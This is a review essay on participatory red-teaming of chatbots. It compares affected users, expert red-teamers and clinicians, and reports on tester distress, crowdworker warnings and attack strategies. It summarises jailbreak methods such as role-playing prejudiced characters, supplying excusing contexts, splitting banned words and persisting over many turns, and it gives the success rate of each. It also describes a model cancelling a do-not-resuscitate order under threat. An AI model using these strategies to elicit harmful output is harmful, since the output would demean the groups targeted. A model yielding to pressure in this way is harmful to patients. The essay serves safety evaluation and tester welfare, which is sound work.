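Affected users know which questions arise in their situation and which polite replies are insulting, and they may also be good at imitating abuse. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) reasons that malicious users rely on common tropes and stereotypes. Members of the targeted group tend to know these best, so their attacks may resemble real ones more closely. *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues) points out that non-experts hold most of the conversations with generative AI, and warns that safety protocols could miss the harms of everyday use if only experts evaluate the systems.

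The published techniques of expert red-teamers include smuggling forbidden words past a filter in fragments, filling a long prompt with examples of compliance, and using an optimisation program to generate the attack text. Guo and colleagues report that non-experts never use these. Experts also tend to persist after a refusal, so they can find failures in models that a tester who gives up at the first refusal would record as safe. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which certain models were 71 percent more vulnerable after five turns of conversation in English.

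Experts' reports are also usually more useful to engineers. The entrants in Guo and colleagues' contest, like many participants at DEF CON 2024, submitted only one example of each fault, so the research team had to rewrite and rerun the prompts to check whether the bias was systematic.

The case for affected users combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- **Elicitation:** affected users elicit harms that other testers do not.
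- **Recognition:** shown the same reply, affected users recognise harms that others overlook.
- **Severity:** affected users judge the seriousness of a harm differently.

If only the recognition claim holds, a developer could leave the attacking to experts and pay affected users to read the transcripts. If the elicitation claim holds, affected users need to do the attacking themselves. If the severity claim holds, they should have a say in which faults engineers fix first.

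### Do affected users elicit different harms?

Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind ran STAR, short for SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming, on an unnamed proprietary model in January 2024. Their 225 testers, all US residents, held 8,360 conversations averaging about 16 turns. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by combining up to five settings: the rule to break, how aggressively to try, the kind of use to imitate, a topic the tester could choose and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. The group could be a race, a gender or both, such as Black women. By design, half of the attacks on a group came from its members and half from outsiders.

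Weidinger and colleagues compared members with outsiders in two roles, as attackers and as raters of finished conversations.

| Measure | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Hate speech conversations rated as violations | 50% | 41% | < 0.01 |
| Stereotype conversations rated as violations | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

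The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if membership had no effect. Members and outsiders did not differ significantly in attack success at the usual 0.05 threshold, but the data don't rule out a real difference. For breaking any rule, the 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the *p*-value, runs from a 1-point disadvantage for members to a 13-point advantage. For breaking the assigned rule, it runs from a 9-point disadvantage to a 3-point advantage.

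The design also limits what the result can show about the elicitation claim, because the instructions told every tester which rule to break and which group to target. Members therefore had little opportunity to pick a harm that outsiders would not have thought of. The comparison tests whether membership helps someone reach an assigned target. The outsiders were recruits from the same pool, not expert red-teamers, and differed from the members only in race or gender.

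Another analysis in the same paper supports a broader version of the claim, because the kind of conversation that users flagged most often was one that testers rarely tried. The researchers took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources: STAR, Anthropic's 2022 exercise, the 2023 DEF CON challenge, and conversations that real users had flagged because a proprietary model behaved badly. They sorted the conversations by embedding into twenty clusters, which reviewers labelled by topic. Advice and recommendations formed the largest cluster of flagged conversations, with 954 out of 3,165, or 30 percent. The same cluster held 1.3 percent of the STAR conversations, 0.5 percent of Anthropic's and 0.4 percent of those from DEF CON.

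Some of those complaints may have been about useless rather than harmful advice, and Weidinger and colleagues caution that differences in writing style can affect the embeddings. Unlike real users, STAR's testers also couldn't upload documents. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that red-teamers who start from a list of forbidden content will neglect much of what goes wrong in ordinary use.

Guo and colleagues let testers choose the harm themselves. Their contest, the Bias-a-thon, asked for prompts meant to elicit biased output but didn't impose a definition of bias. Over three weeks at Penn State University in the autumn of 2023, 52 students, staff and faculty submitted 75 prompts, mostly for ChatGPT. The researchers later interviewed nine entrants and identified seven strategies. Four also appear in the expert literature: role-play, hypothetical scenarios, false information, and a claim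 that the request is for research. The other three were asking about a subject the entrant knew well, asking leading questions about controversies, and probing for groups that the training data probably under-represented.

One entrant, for example, asked for ten love stories and received none about a gay couple. Another asked for pictures of academics at a computer science conference and got both men and women, but when the entrant asked for academics winning awards, the pictures showed only men. An undergraduate asked a model whether to hire a data science student or an AI system for an analysis job. The model chose the AI system, which the undergraduate considered unjustified self-preference. Students about to look for work have more reason than most engineers to ask that question.

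Experts might also have found these faults. Guo and colleagues compared their entrants' strategies with published techniques and did not ask any experts to compete. Researchers publish techniques that are technically new, so an expert's simple question about a familiar subject would not appear in that literature. Six of the nine interviewees also studied or worked in computing or a closely related field. The contest uncovered biases of eight types, including gender, race, age and disability, and Guo and colleagues note with regret that researchers had been reporting many of them for years.

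The contest's reproduction rate also rests on a lenient test. The team adapted 66 of the prompts for repeated testing on nine language models and counted 53 of them, or 80 percent, as reproducible. A prompt that forced a choice between two options passed if any model picked the same option in more than 70 percent of its 20 runs. If all nine models had chosen at random, about 32 percent of such prompts would have passed. An open-ended prompt passed if any model gave even one biased reply. Several models favoured one option so strongly that chance cannot account for most of the passes, but fewer prompts would probably pass a stricter test.

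### What clinicians and engineers find together

In medicine, affected users and experts can be the same people, because clinicians are domain experts and also the intended users of many clinical AI tools. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 people at Stanford University and put at least one clinician and one computing specialist at each table. The teams wrote 376 prompts based on realistic cases. The researchers ran these on three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and later on GPT-4o, and medically trained reviewers judged 20.1 percent of the 1,504 replies inappropriate. GPT-3.5 had handled 81 of the prompts well that at least one later model answered inappropriately.

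The organisers observed that participants with medical backgrounds contributed specific and ethically difficult scenarios, while technical participants described ways to test the models' limits. Finding some of the faults seems to have required both kinds of expertise. When a tester asked directly whether Black patients require a racial correction in estimates of kidney function, the models often warned that the correction is no longer recommended. They warned less often when asked to calculate the estimate with the biased equation. Finding this fault takes a clinician's knowledge that the equation is out of date and a red-teamer's habit of rephrasing a question as a task.

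Persistence also helped testers find failures. In one conversation, GPT-3.5 played an oncologist whose elderly patient had declined resuscitation. A relative demanded that the doctor reverse the decision, and the model offered to review the case. When the relative threatened to sue, it agreed to suspend the do-not-resuscitate order for the night. A tester who had stopped after the first reply would have missed this failure, but a clinician would know how often families apply this kind of pressure.

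Because every team was mixed, the exercise cannot show what clinicians or engineers would have found alone. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with the same limitation. In August 2024, 46 conference participants, 18 of them with clinical backgrounds, formed 12 groups and tested four models for about two hours. They began with a clinician's account of daily work and looked for tasks in which a model might help. The organisers told them to assume good intentions, since a doctor using such a tool would be trying to help a patient. The groups reported 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful replies.

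Balazadeh and colleagues write that clinicians can identify faults that developers without clinical expertise may not recognise. That is plausible, but their study had no comparison group of developers working alone. Two to four months later, they tried to reproduce faults on the models that had first shown them and succeeded in 27 of 37 attempts (73 percent). The other attempts may have failed because developers had updated the models or because the models' replies vary at random.

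### Do they recognise harms that others overlook?

STAR provides the most direct evidence for the recognition claim. Normally, only members of a demographic group rated conversations about that group, but the researchers also had outsiders rate some of them for comparison. Only group members rated 59 percent of the conversations about demographic groups, only outsiders rated 24 percent, and both rated 17 percent.

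Members rated 50 percent of hate speech conversations as violations, compared with 41 percent for outsiders. For stereotypes, the difference was only three points and not significant. The figures for both rules combined are less reliable, because the paper reports the outsiders' rate as 30 percent in its text and 39 percent in its table. Neither can be an average of the two rules, since the outsiders' rate was 41 percent for each. Members and outsiders also mostly rated different conversations, which could explain part of the gap between them.

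The raters' written comments help explain the numbers. Members were more likely to object when a reply alluded to their group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders more often accepted a refusal or a disclaimer as evidence that the model had followed the rule, but they also appeared more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. Each group noticed problems that the other tended to miss, so a panel made up only of members would also miss some.

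Raters who flag more are not necessarily more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues argue that group members' ratings deserve priority because lived experience is a form of expertise on what offends one's own group. This is convincing for slights, where the harm depends largely on how the people concerned take the remark, but less so where raters disagree about what a rule means, as they did over whether a fictional story about discrimination promotes it. When two raters were at least two steps apart on the four-point scale, the researchers asked a third to read both explanations and give a separate rating. Overall agreement among raters was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a developer who consults one member of a group can't assume that others would agree.

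In medicine, recognising a harmful answer often takes training that patients lack. One group in Balazadeh and colleagues' workshop described a 79-year-old woman with severe knee pain and asked GPT-4o, in the role of a knee surgeon, for her surgical options. It named total knee replacement as the most definitive option, an answer that would have looked thorough to most patients. But her other symptoms suggested sciatica or an inflamed bursa, for which a knee replacement would be the wrong operation.

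Other faults from the same workshop required no medical knowledge to recognise. A participant uploaded the same X-ray twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and the model described how much straighter the spine had become. The skill lay in devising the test. Chang and colleagues found errors that were harder to catch. In some cases, the model cited real articles, with the correct authors and journals, that did not support its claims. Their reviewers had to look up the articles to discover this.

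Neither medical exercise compared clinicians with patients, who would suffer most of the harm. Patients would probably miss a wrong diagnosis more often than clinicians, but they might be quicker to notice that an explanation is frightening or impossible to follow at home.

### Do they judge severity differently?

The severity claim has the least evidence behind it. STAR's raters chose among "definitely broken", "probably broken", "probably not broken" and "definitely not broken", so their answers show how sure they were that the model had broken a rule. Members chose "definitely broken" more often than outsiders and "definitely not broken" less often. They may have considered the violations worse, but they could also have been more certain about violations they considered minor.

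The medical studies do not compare how patients and clinicians rate severity either. Balazadeh and colleagues planned to judge their workshop by the number and severity of the faults it uncovered, but their results classify the faults by type of error, such as hallucination or fixation on a misleading detail. Chang and colleagues' reviewers judged whether a reply was unsafe but did not rate how unsafe it was. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which clinicians rated GPT-4's draft answers to simulated messages from cancer patients, and judged that 11 of 156 could lead to severe harm and one to death. Comparing these ratings with patients' would require patients to rate the same drafts.

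Developers make such judgements without consulting the people concerned. One dataset builder told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that most prompts in a dataset concerned illegal activities because these were the most important, and that fake news about celebrities was less severe. A person whose reputation had suffered from a false story might well disagree. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports a more specific example from a red-teamer in China whose team had surveyed users of an AI weather service. Elderly people who received one false alert were unlikely to trust the technology again, and the red-teamer thought the damage might be irreparable. An engineer could easily class a single false alert as a minor bug. However, this is one practitioner's account of a survey, and it doesn't include ratings from engineers.

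### What a fair comparison would require

None of these studies gave lay testers and expert red-teamers the same system, time and pay. STAR tested the recognition claim fairly directly, but only by comparing members of a group with outsiders. None of the studies directly tested the elicitation claim against experts, and none directly tested the severity claim at all.

A suitable trial could build on STAR's design. Affected users and expert red-teamers would attack the same model for the same number of paid hours, and both groups would choose their own targets. Raters from each group would judge all the transcripts without knowing who produced them, and would rate separately whether a reply was harmful and how serious the harm was. The elicitation claim would be supported if both sets of raters found more kinds of harm in the affected users' transcripts. The recognition claim would be supported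 if affected-user raters found more harm than expert raters did in every transcript, regardless of who wrote the prompts.

The trial would need about 1,000 attacks from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in success rates like the one in STAR, where the rates were 35 and 41 percent. It would need more in practice, because attacks by the same person resemble one another. Researchers would have to count distinct faults as well as successes.

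### How far professional red-teamers are from users

The available interviews suggest that many professional red-teamers do not work closely with users, which leaves more for affected users to add as testers. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or do closely related work, and found that few drew on user research to decide which harms to look for. Some tried to imagine themselves as users. When asked whom they were protecting, the interviewees gave vague and inconsistent answers, ranging from teenagers to gullible people. One company did recruit users, but it chose particularly aggressive ones and employed them as attackers.

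Organisations sometimes relied on domain experts to speak for users, but the experts did not always know how users would respond to an AI system. One company asked psychologists, who knew how patients respond to a therapist, to guide the development of a therapy chatbot. They suggested standard psychological questionnaires. The questionnaires themselves had no faults, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when they came from an AI system. Many users were also impatient with long assessments, so the company shortened them.

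Ren and colleagues' interviews also weaken part of the case for experts. One red-teamer said that knowing how colleagues had trained a model made testers less creative and their attacks more predictable. Another received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would reproduce them. Most organisations tested late in development, when repairs were expensive. In one company, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Even when an expert's report is one that engineers can act on, the problems it describes may go unrepaired.

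The dataset practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed all had backgrounds in computer science. None had worked with experts from other fields on red-teaming, although one said that only a specialist could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. The practitioners mostly assessed risk for a generic population, without asking how it might differ for young or elderly people. Their own circumstances also influenced what they included in their datasets. One team collected examples of stigma by asking people and reading papers, then kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between the two countries.

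These interviews cover only parts of the field. More than half of Ren and colleagues' participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and 15 of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed were doctoral students. Large developers that hire outside specialists may be closer to their users.

### Is participation extractive?

Critics object that inviting affected people to test AI systems can exploit them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite Delgado and colleagues' argument that participatory evaluation tends to be extractive, because organisers consult users or advocacy groups but give them no say in decisions or in how to interpret the results. Singh and colleagues raise the same concern when they ask whether red-teaming treats the public as something to secure or as a resource to use. On this view, the developer gets a safer product and better publicity, while the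 testers relive unpleasant experiences and get little in return.

Ren and colleagues' account of paid red-teaming partly supports the objection. They found that students, recent graduates and women often did the work and had little authority in their organisations. At one company, men who found it distressing to review AI-generated pornography left or moved to other tasks, and managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. The interviewees were employees. Affected users could face a heavier burden, since the abuse they elicit may be about themselves.

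Fair pay and working conditions partly answer the objection. STAR paid its testers at least the local living wage, gave them time to rest and let them withdraw. The Bias-a-thon offered four prizes of between $250 and $1,000, so most of its 52 entrants received no prize money. Organisers can also credit testers for their work. Balazadeh and colleagues named the workshop's contributors and listed many of them as co-authors, but such credit is worth more to a clinician or researcher than to most members of the public.

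Participants may benefit in other ways. Chang and colleagues report that clinicians learned which errors to watch for in their own use of AI, and the team published its prompts and annotations so that others could test new models with them. Data & Society, the research institute that co-produced Singh and colleagues' report, presents red-teaming as an opportunity to include diverse communities in AI governance. Guo and colleagues add that leaving evaluation to experts also carries an ethical risk. People whom developers exclude from testing are still affected by the product and by a definition of harm that someone else chose.

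But Delgado and colleagues' complaint is mainly about power, which neither wages nor credit provides. STAR gave members of a group considerable influence over whether a reply counted as a violation, but the rules came from a company policy that testers had no role in writing and whose specific wording the researchers did not disclose. Singapore's 2024 challenge went further by letting participants add categories of bias before testing began. A developer could go further still by giving affected testers a vote on which faults to repair first. This would change the order of repairs if they judge severity differently from engineers.

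## A study of people testing for prejudice against their own group

Affected users who test a system for prejudice against their own group have to provoke abuse before they can report it. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) examined the attacks these testers make and how the work affects them. Twenty students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea each spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express prejudice against people with their educational background.

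The Korean word *jibangdae*, which joins the words for "region" and "university", is a derogatory term for universities outside the Seoul area. Employers often screen out their graduates or rate them below graduates of elite universities for the same work, and the stigma extends to friendship, dating and marriage. Admission to an elite university depends partly on family income, home address and access to good schooling. But because a degree looks like a fair reward for effort, the prejudice is easy to justify and outsiders may overlook it.

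### Recruitment, training and safeguards

Kim and colleagues advertised for participants on two Korean online communities, Blind for professionals and Everytime for students. The announcement warned that the study might involve offensive content about applicants' education, and 117 people expressed interest. A screening survey asked them to describe past discomfort over the stereotype and checked for symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The researchers excluded the seven applicants who reported any symptom of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness, because the task might re-traumatise them, and gave them information about counselling. The 20 people selected were aged 19 to 38, and 14 were women. Each received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours.

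The session began with a 20-minute lesson. It covered real cases of discriminatory AI systems, explained red-teaming as a way to find faults before release, and showed testers how to save conversations and judge whether a reply was harmful. Testers also received an optional hint card with fill-in templates for six strategies:

- having the model play a prejudiced character
- presenting a discriminatory scene
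- asking for a supposedly objective report of what society thinks
- inviting the model to agree with a prejudice
- supplying a context that seems to excuse the request
- giving instructions indirectly

The example prompts dealt with unrelated subjects, since the researchers didn't want to steer testers towards particular attacks.

Testers worked over a video call and chose the chatbot they knew best or most wanted to attack. Fifteen tested only ChatGPT, one tested both ChatGPT and Gemini, and the other four tested Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for distress and could end the session. Testers could stop at any time and still receive full payment. After the task, testers had a break with a five-minute breathing meditation, which the paper calls optional in one place and mandatory in another. They were then interviewed and debriefed,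 and could request free counselling for a week. This is far more support than most of the Chinese companies in Ren and colleagues' interviews gave their red-teamers.

### Turning remembered discrimination into attacks

The testers made 82 attempts, about four each. They judged 52 of them successful (63 percent), 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. Attacks took 6.7 turns of conversation on average, and the longest took 26. Kim and colleagues report that most testers struggled at first but quickly became more skilful after their first success.

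The testers drew on discrimination they had experienced, stories they had heard from others, and situations they feared. Older students had told one tester, a 20-year-old private tutor, that parents in a certain area usually wanted tutors from prestigious universities. He wondered whether people really talked that way, so he asked ChatGPT to write a scene in which a parent interviews a tutor from a regional university and then disparages him to a friend. In one reply, the parent said the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence, details the model had made up. Other testers wrote about blind dates, job interviews, and a family meal with condescending relatives.

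Testers also used their feelings to decide what to ask next, pressing further when a reply brought back the unease they had felt during real discrimination. One said his follow-up questions came from his own understanding of the situation. Another argued that someone who had not experienced the stereotype could not ask deeper questions. These accounts describe a plausible way for affected users to elicit harms that others would not, but the study included no outsiders for comparison.

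Many attacks explicitly asked for a prejudiced character, so some of the successes show only that a chatbot will write insults on request. The testers also had doubts about this, and they rated some harmful replies "ambiguous" when their prompt had stated the stereotype too directly.

The researchers sorted the model behaviours that testers had marked into seven harmful types, with 139 instances, and three safe types, with 41. The most common harmful behaviour, with 35 instances, was assuming that regional universities or their graduates were inferior. In 27 instances the model presented discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it, in 17 it added prejudices that the tester had not supplied, and in 11 it offered to make the content more biased. Some replies advised testers to overcome discrimination through their own efforts, which an outsider could easily have taken for encouragement,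 but testers consistently rated this advice as harmful.

The excess of harmful behaviours is to be expected, because the testers were trying to elicit discrimination. Kim and colleagues nevertheless interpret it as a sign that the models have more ways to discriminate than to object. Developers can learn more from the complaint of one tester, who found it hypocritical when a model repeated the same safe answer and wanted it to give varied reasons against discrimination.

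Relying on the testers' own ratings can also undercount harmful replies. Testers found it particularly hard to rate replies that supported a stereotype with statistics or apparently logical arguments. Many felt hurt by these replies but rated them as safe because they believed they should be objective. A second rating by other members of the group, who had not written the prompts, would have helped show whether the replies were harmless or just hard to argue with.

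### Did the hint card narrow the attacks?

To classify the attacks, the researchers started with the six strategies on the card, dropped indirect instruction, and added a category for intensifying the conversation, in which the tester pushes for more aggressive or emotional language. An attack could use several strategies, so they counted 104 uses across the 82 attempts.

| Strategy | Uses | Testers who used it | Successful uses |
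|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a prejudiced character | 37 | 17 | 26 (70%) |
| Inviting agreement with a prejudice | 25 | 14 | 17 (68%) |
| Asking what society thinks | 16 | 10 | 7 (44%) |
| Presenting a discriminatory scene | 11 | 10 | 9 (82%) |
| Intensifying the conversation | 9 | 7 | 9 (100%) |
| Supplying an excusing context | 6 | 5 | 6 (100%) |

The entropy of these uses is 1.61, which gives an effective number of strategies of exp(1.61) ≈ 5.0 out of a possible six, so the attacks were diverse by this measure. Individual testers used about three of the six strategies on average.

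However, 95 of the 104 uses (91 percent) fall into categories that the card supplied. Other details suggest that the card influenced the testers. Most kept it open in a separate browser window throughout the task. Several reused a successful framework with new characters. One of these testers made eight attacks, five through role-play, and often kept the same strategy as she changed the topic from job interviews to online forums to dating.

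The 91 percent figure still can't prove that the card narrowed the attacks, because the coders started from the same card. A coder who already has a category called "presenting a discriminatory scene" will tend to put an unfamiliar kind of story there instead of creating a new category. The categories are also broad enough to cover much of what people would try without the card. For example, entrants in Guo and colleagues' contest also used role-play and hypothetical scenarios. One of Kim and colleagues' testers ignored the card and looked up jailbreaking techniques in academic papers, but the table doesn't show whether this led to anything different.

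To find out, researchers would have to give the card to a randomly chosen half of the testers. Coders who had never seen the card would then develop categories from all the transcripts, without knowing which testers had received it. If the card narrows attacks, the testers who received it should have a lower effective number of strategies. Measuring the lesson's effect would need a similar test, since all 20 testers took it.

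Testers said the templates helped them develop an intuition for the task, but they wanted more guidance, preferably examples about regional universities or successful prompts from other participants. Such examples might raise the success rate, though people who see an example often copy it.

The success rates in the table are a poor guide to which strategies work best. Six successes in six attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 54 percent. Testers are also most likely to intensify a conversation when the model has already begun to cooperate, which would explain why this strategy never failed. The low rate for asking what society thinks may partly reflect testers' reluctance to call a factual-sounding reply harmful. Successful attacks used 1.4 strategies on average, compared with 1.0 for unsuccessful ones. Combining strategies may have helped, but testers might also have added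 a second strategy because the first was working.

### Distress, pride and self-esteem

The testers completed psychological questionnaires immediately before and after the 45-minute task. In the table below, *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The last two values of *d* are calculated from the test statistics that Kim and colleagues report.

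| Measure | Change | *d* | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Negative affect (unpleasant emotions) | Rose | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Stigma consciousness (expecting others to judge one by the stereotype) | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem (how one values one's group and one's place in it) | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | Not significant | 0.27 | 0.241 |
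| Positive affect (pleasant emotions) | Not significant | 0.08 | 0.708 |

The rise in distress was large. If the changes were normally distributed, a *d* of 1.08 would mean that about 86 percent of testers finished the task more distressed than they began. The fall in collective self-esteem is less certain, because its *p*-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing six outcomes. Two of the scale's four parts fell significantly: how testers thought others regarded their group, and how worthy they felt as members of it.

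Kim and colleagues emphasise that individual self-esteem remained stable while collective self-esteem declined. They suggest that testers protected themselves by treating a painful experience as a contribution to their community. This may be right, but the results don't establish that the two measures changed by different amounts. Individual self-esteem also fell slightly, and a study of 20 people has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change only if *d* is about 0.66 or more. The study could easily have missed a drop in individual self-esteem as large as the one in collective self-esteem.

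Testers who were more frustrated by the task had larger increases in negative affect, and those who reported more effort tended to lose more self-esteem. Those who were satisfied with their university had smaller increases in distress. These correlations come from an exploratory analysis of 20 people, so they are best treated as suggestions for later studies.

In the interviews, most testers described the experience positively. Fourteen of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short, and many wanted to take part again. They felt they had discovered how easily people can manipulate a chatbot, and some planned to follow AI legislation or to be more careful about trusting AI. One woman said her wounds had to "accumulate for AI to become more ethically robust". Others were glad of a rare chance to discuss educational prejudice openly.

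Testers had mixed feelings whether their attacks succeeded or failed. One was proud of completing an attack, although the reply had saddened her, while another was angry at how well hers had worked. When an attack failed, some were comforted by replies that defended their group. But a man whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of repeatedly trying to make ChatGPT say that he was inferior.

Five testers had reactions serious enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the discriminatory replies instead of contesting them. Others felt tense, drained or ashamed, or feared that their future might not turn out well. The tester who described pride mixed with sadness was among the five, so a tester's enthusiasm does not rule out harm. The man whose attacks all failed was also among them. He had said during recruitment that the stereotype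 did not make him uncomfortable at all, which suggests that asking people how sensitive they are is not a reliable way to screen them.

The evidence for the benefits is weaker than the evidence for the harms. Kim and colleagues measured distress before and after the task, but their evidence for agency and empowerment comes from interviews the research team conducted shortly afterwards. The testers had just heard that their work would make AI safer, and some may have wanted to please the interviewers. A questionnaire on agency before and after the task would have allowed a fairer comparison.

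### What the study leaves open

Because everyone in the study belonged to the stigmatised group, the study does not show whether membership made the attacks better or the distress worse. Graduates of Seoul universities might have found the same faults with less distress, or missed most of them. Expert red-teamers might have made the models fail faster but written less realistic scenes. Another useful comparison would have the same regional graduates test for prejudice against another group. If their distress rose just as much, the cause would be offensive content in general, and developers could not prevent the distress by assigning testers to stereotypes about other groups.

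Kim and colleagues rightly screened out people at high risk, so an organiser who recruits without screening may see more severe reactions. The volunteers also applied after reading a warning, so they were probably more willing to face this material than most members of their group.

No one knows how long the effects lasted. The testers filled in the second questionnaire before the meditation and debriefing, so the scores don't show whether either helped. None reported sustained distress afterwards, but the researchers did not measure it again. Related research gives some reason to expect that distress fades. *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* describes an experiment in which 123 undergraduates read a passage about physical and sexual assault. Their distress, measured on the same scale that Kim and colleagues used, was higher right after reading than two and fourteen days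 later. But a changed view of how society regards one's group might last longer than a reaction to a story, especially in someone who does this testing every week.

### Protecting adult testers

Red-teaming can distress people even when the abuse is not about them. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) compare red-teamers with content moderators, who review harmful posts for online platforms. Red-teamers also help to create the harmful material, often by imitating a malicious user. Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor" and argue that taking an active part in something harmful can cause guilt and shame even when the victim is not real. In one experiment they cite, people who gave electric shocks to a virtual learner showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she did not exist. The effect was weaker but still present when she communicated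 only by text.

Pendse and colleagues note that the red-teamers in Anthropic's exercise felt positive about their tasks, while those in other research and in the press described nightmares, intrusive thoughts and persistent guilt. The severity of the content and the length of the work probably explain some of the difference.

Pendse and colleagues borrow several of their proposed safeguards from acting. After playing a disturbing character, actors may "de-role" by doing something that reminds them who they are apart from the character. They may also debrief by talking with others about how the part felt. A red-teamer could use a separate username or computer profile for attacks and talk to colleagues afterwards. Pendse and colleagues also recommend varied assignments, and suggest that testers learn their own warning signs, such as poor sleep or heavier drinking, so they know when to limit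 their exposure.

De-roling might have helped the tester in Kim and colleagues' study who felt guilty about writing prejudiced prompts and pretending that other people's experiences were her own. It would have helped less with testers who came to believe what the model wrote about them. One reasoned that the training data reflects society, and said of the chatbot's replies that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". The hint card may have encouraged this belief, since one of its strategies is to ask the model what it has learned about a group from its data. The lesson could have explained that a reply to such a prompt does not measure public opinion.

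Kim and colleagues recommend teaching testers more about how AI systems produce biased or unfounded statements, and about the history of the discrimination they will encounter. They also propose giving testers credit for recording good replies as well as harmful ones. Developers would then have examples of answers that members of the group find respectful, and testers could succeed without having to hear an insult. But collecting good replies would leave testers less time to find faults.

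Limits on exposure involve a similar trade-off. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a project in which people labelled potentially hateful social media posts and answered questions about their own experiences of marginalisation. Several disclosed discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status. The researchers capped the number of turns in these conversations, ended them with a wind-down, and did not press people who gave brief answers on sensitive subjects. A cap on turns suits an interview, but in red-teaming it would rule out the long conversations where some failures appear. A limit on total hours, or a break after each successful attack, would interfere less with the testing.

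*AURA* (2024), a framework for supporting people who do this kind of work, argues that support should be tailored to the individual and that managers at every level should promote it. It covers recruitment and retention as well as wellness and tools, so it suits permanent staff better than people who do a single task online.

### Warning crowdworkers about harmful content

Crowdworkers usually have no counsellor watching and may learn what a task involves only after they have started. Qian, Suh and colleagues (*Worker Discretion Advised*, 2025) asked how organisers should disclose the risks. They held individual design sessions with 11 crowdworkers, 15 people who design tasks, and three representatives of crowdwork platforms. Participants described their experiences and then criticised mock-up warnings, ranging from a generic "sensitive content" label to detailed versions with examples and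 a severity scale.

Workers wanted specific details about what they would see. Many task designers feared that these details would drive workers away, and one predicted that most workers would switch on a filter for sensitive tasks if they had one. But 117 people expressed interest in the Korean study's 20 places despite an explicit warning. A warning may still change who applies. If it keeps away the people a prejudice has hurt most, it will protect them, but the study may lose the testers who know that prejudice best.

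People also disagree about what needs a warning. One task designer took "sensitive" to mean private information about workers, while another thought of the notices before films with nudity or violence. One worker was upset by a task with no warning and supposed that its designer had seen nothing sensitive in it. Several of the same researchers separately interviewed 23 task designers, who also needed help recognising and communicating risks. A platform representative suggested telling workers the odds of seeing a type of harmful content, such as one in a hundred. This would be difficult in red-teaming because no one knows in advance what the system will produce.

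Even an accurate warning has limits. One worker learned that they could not tolerate scenes of injury only after seeing a violent fight in a task. *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* cites six studies in which people responded to distressing texts and films in much the same way with or without a warning. So although a warning helps people decide whether to take part, those who accept still need a way to stop.

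Crowdworkers often lose their payment if they stop a task early. One told Qian and colleagues about a task that became increasingly stressful but offered no way to skip the worst parts. Several workers wanted at least partial pay when they leave because of the content. Some task designers agreed, and one added that unfinished work would still be useful. Kim and colleagues went further and promised full payment, which is easy to afford with 20 participants. A platform with thousands of workers would have to guard against people who accept tasks and abandon them just for the payment.

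Higher pay is more contentious. One worker earned about $12.50 an hour for this kind of work, and several thought $30 to $50 would be fair. Some task designers worried that higher pay would tempt vulnerable people to ignore the warnings. One proposed leaving the extra pay out of the advertisement, but workers would then have to decide without knowing how much the task paid. A platform representative suggested letting workers choose between answering a harmful question and doing five extra harmless ones for the same money. That would work only if the platform had enough harmless tasks.

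The participants also disagreed about who should help a worker after a distressing task. Some researchers include the number of an outside helpline. One worker dismissed this as a gesture and argued that whoever sets the task should provide the help. One platform had given workers access to mental health professionals during a red-teaming task, but each platform and task designer still decides whether to offer such support.

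## Simulations of how instructions change attacks

The Korean study could not show how its lesson and hint card shaped the attacks. Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of instructions directly, with language models in place of human testers. They varied only the instructions. One of the five sets came from the Korean study. They took the features to test from their review of 228 exercises and methods.

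### Thirteen ways in which instructions vary

For the review, Feffer and colleagues collected cases from earlier surveys, searched four research databases, and followed references until they found nothing new. Three of the researchers read overlapping parts of the collection and sorted the differences between instructions into thirteen dimensions.

| Dimension | Range in practice | In the simulation |
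|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | Any harmful behaviour, or one named area such as medicine | Varied |
| Length | One line to several hundred words | Recorded |
| Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete worked attacks | Recorded |
| Definitions of harm | None, a short gloss, or a taxonomy with criteria | Recorded |
| Expertise required | None, or a professional licence | Fixed |
| Target and access | A chat window, or direct programming access to an AI agent | Target varied |
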